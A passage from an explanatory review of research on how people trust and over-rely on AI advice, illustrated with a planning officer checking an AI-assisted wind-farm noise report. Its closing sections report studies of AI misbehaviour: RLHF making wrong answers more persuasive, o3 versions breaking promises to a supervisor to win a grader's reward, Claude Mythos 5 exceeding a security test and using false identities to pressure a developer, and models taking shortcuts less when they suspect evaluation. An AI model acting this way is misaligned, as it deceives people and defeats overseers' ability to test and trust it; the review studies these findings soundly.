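| Information about training and testing: available / unavailable | 2.4 / 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Stakes: meal plan / prison sentence | 2.4 / 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Model: interpretable / black box | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Trainer: data scientists / automated system | 2.3 / 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations for other people: available / unavailable | 2.3 / 2.2 | 0.01 |
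| AI's confidence: available / unavailable | 2.3 / 2.2 | below 0.01, not significant |
| Final decision: human / AI | 2.3 / 2.2 | below 0.01, not significant |

The most influential factor was a promise that information about the AI's training data and accuracy would be available. Participants never saw this information, and the promise would have been the same however accurate the AI was. The effect on trustworthiness ratings is somewhat inflated because one of the four questionnaire items asked whether the decision-maker needed more information about training and testing. But the promise had a similar effect on ratings of technical competence, which did not include that item, so the wording does not fully explain the result.

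A more recent study is closer to impact assessment. In *EJAI*, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to act as residents preparing for a town hall meeting about a proposed data centre. Each person used three tools for eight minutes each. One was a map of environmental and social statistics, with documents and public testimony. Another added a chatbot that cited its sources. The third, EJAI, also pointed out missing evidence and let participants question two AI characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive.

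Some participants checked the AI's claims carefully. One distrusted a claim about job creation because the evidence came mainly from Google. But the same participant said that the map's figures "felt, like, official", and another took them at face value, later noting that little on the screen showed where they came from. The figures may well have been sound, but these participants had no better evidence for the map than for the chatbot, and they judged the chatbot more strictly. An officer reading a noise chapter could easily do the same, querying the AI's paragraphs but accepting the coloured contour map beside them, even if both came from the same faulty turbine table.

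However, people do not always check AI text more than maps. In a preliminary study with ten other participants, the five who had an AI assistant generally relied on it for answers and did little checking. One said they had looked at the documents less because the AI was "just very tempting". In the main study, the researchers counted 12 passages in which participants using the chatbot verified something and 13 in which they simply accepted it. With EJAI, the counts were 21 and 5. EJAI combined several new features, so it is unclear which of them, if any, encouraged checking.

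One participant took agreement between EJAI's two characters as a sign that a claim was credible. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence, because both characters used the same documents and the same underlying model.

### Judging at second hand

The villagers near the wind farm will probably never use the noise software, but they will deal with the developer, the consultants and the planning authority. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that other people influenced trust in AI more than the system's features did, based on interviews with seven AI practitioners and seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly as job applicants. Practitioners said that users who trusted the development team could trust a system before it existed, and that good reports from other users helped. One applicant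 said that trust in a system went together with trust in the people using it. Another interviewee thought that people trusted Tesla's products because they liked Elon Musk.

Fourteen interviews, with participants recruited partly through colleagues and friends, cannot measure how much each influence matters. The practitioners were also describing what they thought made other people trust AI. But the finding is compatible with Ashoori and Weisz's results, because their participants had only a written description and nobody to ask. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also provides some support from software development. In that study, 57.5% of respondents said they would consider the prompter's expertise when reviewing AI-written code, while 32.3% chose the AI tool's reputation. Academic researchers have studied these relationships less. The 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed focus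 mainly on technical attributes.

Schlicker and colleagues call a recommendation or certificate a secondary cue, because it results from someone else's assessment of the system. Secondary cues save a lot of work, and few planning officers could test acoustic software themselves. But they also reflect the assessor's standards, which may differ from the officer's. A consultancy may sincerely recommend the software because it halves drafting time, and the officer may take "it works well" to mean that it predicts noise accurately. Secondary cues can also be incomplete or fraudulent. A vendor might publish an overall accuracy figure but not the number of houses where the software missed a breach of the limit, and Volkswagen's emissions data were fraudulent.

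Second-hand opinions are also easy to count twice. If four authorities adopt the software because a fifth did, an officer who sees five satisfied authorities may be relying on only one assessment. A brand's popularity has a similar weakness, and Schlicker and colleagues cite it as an example of a cue that indicates little about a system's quality.

Eight of the fourteen interviewees said that certification influences trust. Five of those eight, all people affected by AI decisions, stressed that its influence depends on who issues the certificate. One practitioner was not convinced that certification would build trust at all.

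### Do people rely on the AI they say they trust?

People who say they trust an AI more are somewhat more likely to follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust scores and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendations, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. If both measures were normally distributed, about 64% of people with above-average trust would also follow the AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

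People sometimes rely on an AI they say they don't trust. Participants in an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and one explained that it was the only option at two in the morning. They trusted human experts but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. A junior planner might similarly ask a chatbot about decibels to avoid looking ignorant in front of the acoustician.

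Schlicker and colleagues explain part of the gap by separating the point at which someone becomes willing to depend on a system from the point at which they do. The second point depends on the stakes, so an officer who trusts the noise software may still order independent measurements because the site is next to a hospice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

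Poor measurement may explain some of the gap too. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used questionnaire for mixing statements about trustworthiness ("The system has integrity"), trust ("I can trust the system") and familiarity ("I am familiar with the system"). People can be familiar with software they distrust. Ashoori and Weisz also note that it is unclear what integrity would mean in a machine. An older questionnaire about managers asked employees whether they wished they could keep an eye on top management, which is closer to what trust involves.

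A survey asking planning officers whether they trust AI would therefore reveal little about how they review AI-assisted reports. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, recommends also recording whether people accept, reject or verify what an AI tells them. For the noise chapter, it could be enough to record whether the officer opened Appendix F.

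## Why is it hard to notice when an AI output is wrong?

A language model can write a clear, well-organised account of a wrong result. When people write about something they do not understand, the text often shows it through a vague sentence or a gap in a table. This cue works fairly well with human authors, but readers cannot rely on it with AI-generated text. For example, an officer checking the noise chapter for a wind farm with twelve turbines will find the same fluent paragraphs even if the consultants entered only six.

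### Fluent and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and in the models they tested this was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right, but users normally see only the text. The researchers showed each of 301 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

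One way to score estimates of how likely an answer is to be right is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing scores 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, but participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59–60%, so most of the available information about reliability did not reach them.

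Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at judging whether the answers were correct. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", which is no real difference. They did lower their estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct when the wording was doubtful. These estimates were noticeably better when the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability.

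This experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, so its percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026. The participants were also lay people who could not answer most of the questions themselves. But the effect of length is on readers, and there is no obvious reason why a better model would remove it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI they used almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, it was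 35% without AI and 1% with it.

In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 points. The researchers chose questions that a fairly weak model would get wrong, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest correctly. The study therefore shows how people behave when AI misleads them, but not how often that happens. For a planning authority, it matters if AI makes officials less likely to say "I don't know", because an official who admits to not knowing has a reason to demand more information from the developer.

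### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites the standard division into two kinds of error. In a commission error, people act on a wrong output. The officer might accept the figure of 38 decibels even though residents near similar turbines have measured more. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the chapter leaves out a second farmhouse and the review software raises no warning, the officer may never look at the map.

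The best recent trials are in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

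Doctors given sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors given suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the gap on the faulty cases was about twice as large. Some of the gap may come from the lack of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, and the trial can't separate the two because no group worked without AI.

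In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, even though roughly half of the advice was wrong.

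Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Some of them would have given that tempting answer anyway, so the drop of about 14 points below people working alone is a better measure of the harm.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists deferred less to AI. They saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting it. The pathologists also had the tissue image and were trained to read it. A puzzle with a tempting answer offers no such second source of evidence, nor does a decibel figure whose inputs are in an appendix.

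### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately

A high rate of agreement with an AI says little about whether people use it well, since they should agree often with a system that is often right. The useful cases are those where the person and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right. Researchers therefore record a person's answer, show the AI's answer, and record the final choice. They then calculate two rates:

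- Adoption of right advice: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. A low rate indicates under-reliance.
- Resistance to wrong advice: of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer. A low rate indicates over-reliance.

An officer who accepts every AI output scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Good use of the AI means a high score on both.

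In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 46 doctors answering questions about skin disease. An AI tool searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then displayed an answer with its sources. Across 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the tool's answers.

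| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Adopted the right answer in 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%) |

The two rates are almost equal, but they come from different numbers of decisions. The doctors turned down good advice 61 times and gave up a right answer after seeing bad advice 17 times. By the same counts, the AI alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer than they did by using their judgement. This may not hold for other tools or questions. The comparison also treats all mistakes as equal, although one harmful treatment may outweigh several missed improvements.

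Numerical estimates need a different measure, the weight of advice. It is calculated as (F − I)/(A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. An officer who expects 60 goose deaths, reads an AI forecast of 20 and settles on 40 has given the forecast a weight of (40 − 60)/(20 − 60), or 0.5. The weight doesn't show whether the officer was right to revise the estimate, which depends on how many geese actually die.

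In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' second estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. Performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate.

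### Explanations that persuade

Having an AI explain its output may not help people notice when it is wrong. In the dissertation *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) judged the evidence that explanations increase trust to be inconclusive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an older randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations that should have exposed the bias did not remove the effect.

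Citations are also a kind of explanation. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, and support was a useful sign that the answer was right. On questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Doctors also adopted right advice more often when they saw support (76.9% of the relevant cases) than when they saw none (34.0%).

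But when a source seemed to support the wrong advice, their resistance to it fell from 92.0% to 34.8%, and they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and supporting citations were not assigned at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. Even so, the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on citations as a safeguard. Suppose the wind farm's report cites a real study on geese and turbines, but the study covered a different species in a different season. The officer might open it, see geese and turbines in the title, and assume that it supports the report.

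Explanations can help when they make an error easier to find. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and their over-reliance on it depended on how hard the task and the explanation were to work through. The study is older and its task was artificial, but its reasoning doesn't depend on which AI model is used. A map of the six turbines the noise software used would let the officer see the error in a few seconds, while a paragraph saying that the software accounts for terrain and wind direction would only make the forecast sound better.

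### Effort and time

Proper checking is slow. If a report makes 200 factual claims and each takes 15 minutes to verify, checking them all takes 50 hours, more than a working week. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, treats checking time as the main limit on using AI, ahead of the frequency of errors. A tool that copies data from forms is worth using even if someone reviews every entry, because comparing two numbers is quick. AI saves little time on work that needs judgement, because checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one.

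American public defenders have this problem with video. A case that once had one dashboard recording may now have twelve streams of footage. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) points out that if the lawyers watched all of it to make sure the AI had missed nothing, they would lose the time they had hoped to save. Impact assessment has the further problem that the developer gets a cheaper report while the authority has to spend the 50 hours checking it.

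People reject faulty advice more often when they earn a bonus for each correct answer and learn at once whether they were right. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, participants given both incentives rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% among the others. Even with both, they followed it more often than not. Planning officers have professional reasons to care about accuracy but rarely get immediate feedback, and the experiment does not show whether the bonus or the feedback made the difference.

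Even a reviewer who notices a problem may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts gave low agreement scores to 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and to 10% of the AI's correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right. In a planning office, a reviewer might similarly mark part of a report as doubtful, and the authority might approve the report anyway.

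Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. Shaw and Nave gave half of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy on puzzles with faulty advice fell from 20.4% without the limit to 12.1% with it. But accuracy also fell when the advice was right, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Participants who consulted faulty advice followed it 72.3% of the time under pressure and 74.6% without it, so there was no sign that time pressure made them more likely to accept it. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study did rely more on the AI when short of time. They did not abandon correct assessments more often, but when they did abandon one, their final estimates were further from the truth.

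### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people refuse help from a system that would do better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments on forecasting tasks such as predicting how well business students would perform. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

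Other research from before chatbots found that people preferred advice from machines. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The same year, Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. If officers follow that pattern, they would accept a machine's goose count more readily than its assessment of whether the view from the village matters.

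These results are compatible if aversion depends on seeing the machine fail. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a common expectation that automation will be perfect, which may be why people often underestimate aids that are good but fallible. Earlier findings cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) indicate that people think less of a model's accuracy when it fails at something easy. For example, if the noise chapter gets the parish name wrong, the officer may well stop believing its decibel figures, although the name has little to do with them.

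Users of current chatbots don't see every failure. Shaw and Nave's first group got no feedback, and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of faulty answers rose. In an experiment described earlier, people kept following an assistant they had rated as unreliable. But some people are still averse to AI advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were sceptical of conclusions when they could not see how the model had gathered its evidence, and the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice that seemed to lack a supporting source. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people depend more on more reliable systems, but by less than the improvement justifies.

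An officer who judges outputs by their presentation can accept a wrong noise forecast because it has a tidy table and reject a correct goose count because it doesn't.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Research on searching for rare objects suggests that reviewers may become worse at catching AI mistakes as better models make fewer of them. In the classic 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The experiment did not involve AI, so advances in AI do not make its findings outdated.

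People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Suppose an officer reviews a report with 200 claims, of which 20 are false, and catches 80% of the false claims while wrongly querying 10% of the sound ones. Of the officer's 34 queries, 16 find an error and 18 don't. If only 4 claims are false and the officer works in the same way, about 3 queries find an error and nearly 20 don't. After enough queries that find nothing, most people would start letting doubtful claims pass.

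People may also miss errors because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens, with the T appearing on either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two rates.

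Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better AI cuts the false claims in a report from 20 to 4, but the share the officer catches falls from 80% to 50%. The number of false claims that reach the decision is the number in the report multiplied by the share the officer misses.

| False claims among 200 | Share caught | False claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
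| 4 | 0% | 4 |

A fivefold cut in the AI's errors only halves the number that get past the officer. The better AI is still an improvement, and as many errors would get through as with the old one only if the officer stopped catching them altogether. But an authority that expected a fivefold cut in missed errors would be overconfident.

An increase in volume can cancel the gain from a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half. The same happens here if easier drafting means the authority receives three reports instead of one. With two surviving errors in each report, six false claims reach its decisions instead of four.

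The catch rate falls more steeply in the invented example than Wolfe's results suggest. With his figures, 7 false claims would go undetected if 100 of the 200 claims were false, and 0.6 would go undetected if 2 were false. Cutting errors fiftyfold would therefore cut undetected errors roughly twelvefold, which is less than proportional but still large.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments in which people shifted their standards only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Planning officers seldom find out which false claims they missed, so their standards might shift less. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. All of these experiments used pictures, and reading a report for false statements is a different task.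 The direction of the effect is plausible for planning officers, but its size in these experiments is not a reliable estimate for them.

### Does expertise protect people?

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

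| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled the very experienced radiologists much less often than the others, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study's age has little bearing on whether the result holds for current models. However, radiologists' habits may have changed since 2023, and it would be unusual for a real AI product to be wrong on 30% of cases after a perfect start.

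More recent studies support the idea that experience offers partial protection. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement depended less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, so the people best able to judge the advice benefited least from it. Professionals also have trouble with rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff miss more targets when targets are rare.

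The doctors in Pakistan also had a different kind of expertise, 20 hours of training in AI, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because the study had no untrained group, we can't tell whether the training helped. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 AI-trained doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, warnings about the reliability of each suggestion raised scores by 7.6 points, so training alone had left room for improvement.

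A planning officer who knows planning law well may know very little about acoustics, so an officer reading the noise chapter is probably more like the inexperienced radiologists. The acoustician who signed the chapter has the relevant expertise, but that doesn't help if the acoustician never counted the rows in the turbine table.

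## Can people judge an AI that knows more than they do or may mislead them?

Suppose the wind farm's neighbours hire their own consultant. The developer's AI-assisted chapter predicts 38 decibels at the farmhouse, and the neighbours' AI-assisted report predicts 43. The limit is 40. Both reports use the right vocabulary and look professional. The planning officer, who has never studied acoustics, has to decide which to believe.

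Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone who remains a novice can have good reasons to believe one expert over another. He calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Plato raised a version of the question when Socrates wondered whether a person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind", but Goldman thinks it need not be, because a novice can look at the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, and each kind of evidence works differently when the expert is an AI.

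### Goldman's evidence, applied to an AI

Some of an expert's statements are esoteric, which means a novice cannot tell whether they are true. For the officer, "The ground between the turbines and the farmhouse absorbs 3 decibels" is esoteric, while "The calculation includes all twelve turbines" is exoteric, because anyone can count the rows in the table. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the officer will rarely be able to follow the whole argument.

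Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other's points. If the neighbours' consultant rebuts every point the developer's consultant makes and gets no rebuttal in return, that is some sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. They are almost no evidence of expertise in a language model, because it can produce a polished reply to any objection, whether or not the reply is sound. The officer does better to ask each side for exoteric claims, which a non-expert can verify, and check those.

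Agreement between experts can be strong evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent. Let H be the hypothesis that the noise will stay within the limit. If source X asserts H, the support this gives depends on how much likelier X is to assert it when it is true than when it is false. When source Y then agrees, the officer should multiply that ratio by a second one:

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

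If Y repeats whatever X asserts, true or false, this second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. In Goldman's example of a guru with slavish followers, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose the officer starts at even odds and consults two AI models, each of which is right 80% of the time. Both predict that the noise will stay within the limit.

| How the second model relates to the first | Second ratio | Officer's probability for H |
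|---|---|---|
| Makes its errors independently | 4 | 94% |
| Repeats half of the first model's errors | 1.75 | 88% |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 80% |

Language models learn from much of the same text, so the top row is too optimistic for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An officer who asks three chatbots whether a study of geese exists may therefore learn little more than by asking one.

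Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if followers chose their guru well, because their number would then be evidence about the guru. That defence is harder to make for language models, because their developers probably didn't choose the training text for its accuracy on turbine noise.

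Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since a degree means that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge. An AI's nearest equivalent is an exam or benchmark score. But a person's credential is also evidence of abilities that the exam didn't test. Someone who passed an advanced acoustics exam can almost certainly count to twelve, but it isn't safe to assume that software that passed the same exam can.

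An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The officer knows who paid for each noise report, but may not know what instructions the consultants gave the AI or what the software company wanted. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the other experts a novice might consult will have it too. If most consultancies come to use the same two or three models, a bias in one of those models could spread across the field.

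A track record may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. Once turbines are running, the officer can likewise check either consultant's noise forecasts against meter readings without knowing how the consultant made them. Goldman admits that novices often can't get such records. With AI, the vendor may also have replaced the model that produced the record.

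A track record also supports a new forecast only if the system works the same way when nobody is checking. That is a safe assumption for a formula that predicts noise, but recent experiments give reasons to doubt it for some language models.

### The cuckoo in the nest

Nooteboom raises the possibility that an AI could manipulate an authority into trusting it, though he calls this "still science fiction". Trained as an evolutionary biologist, he compares the authority to birds raising a cuckoo. The cuckoo's egg looks enough like the hosts' own eggs to stay in the nest, and the chick then pushes those eggs out and gets the hosts to feed it. An AI that did something similar would supply the cues that people use to judge it, so studying those cues more carefully might not help.

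The comparison with a cuckoo chick covers several claims that need different evidence. One is that the interests of an AI's designers shape its outputs, another is that training rewards an AI for pleasing people whether or not it is right, and the most alarming is that the AI pursues aims of its own. The comparison fits the claim about training best, because a cuckoo chick does not plan to deceive anyone. Natural selection favoured chicks whose begging worked, much as training favours behaviour that scores well.

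**Designers' interests.** Nooteboom suspects that designers may subtly favour their own commercial or political interests, or those of their funders. There is evidence that an owner's views can influence a chatbot's answers. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said the model had tried to align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions. If so, nobody had ordered the bias. Users could see those searches, but a small bias in a noise forecast would be much harder to spot.

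**Training that rewards pleasing people.** In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a less obvious effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In their experiments, RLHF made answers more convincing to people who had a few minutes to check them, but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

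Much training now uses an automated grader instead of a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this teaches a model to seek the grader's approval. This is hard to tell from the model's behavior, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that does what the developers want.

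The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the grader's supposed preference makes no difference, the two copies should break the promise about equally often.

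| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned from either set of documents, the late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time. Its honesty seems to have depended mostly on what it believed would earn a reward. The versions tested were intermediate ones from a training run without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests. But companies are using more of this kind of training, and Højmark and colleagues expect it to make reward-seeking more common.

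Suppose a vendor trains drafting software on whether planning authorities accepted its chapters. The software would be rewarded for writing accurate chapters, but also for learning what reviewers tend to check. Both strategies would produce the same excellent record of accepted chapters. Højmark and colleagues mention a real system for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Results from the hospitals it was trained on would not have revealed the problem.

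**Aims of its own.** In a security test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real software developer for approval.

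This is poor evidence that Mythos 5 had aims of its own, because it was still working on the task AISI had set. But it did try to deceive a person whose approval it needed, which is closer to the cuckoo than Nooteboom's phrase "science fiction" suggests. An AI that pursues somebody else's goal too single-mindedly could mislead an authority just as badly as one with a secret goal. Still, this incident is very different from an AI quietly winning a planning department's confidence over several years, and it does not show that any system has done that.

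### When a model suspects a test

An AI system may behave better when a company or an authority is testing it, just as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs.

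A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic looked for a connection by examining models' internal activity, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The readings of this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

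*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one artificial task, and peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

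If such a difference held in ordinary use, running more trials with the label would not reveal the shortcut rate in unlabelled work. An authority that ran 300 labelled trials would estimate a rate of 7%, give or take 3 points. Running 3,000 would narrow the margin to about 1 point, but the rate in unlabelled work would still be 34%. The earlier calculation, in which 300 tests without an error suggest an error rate below 1%, assumes that the tests resemble the work. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also shows that it is risky to apply one version's results to the next.

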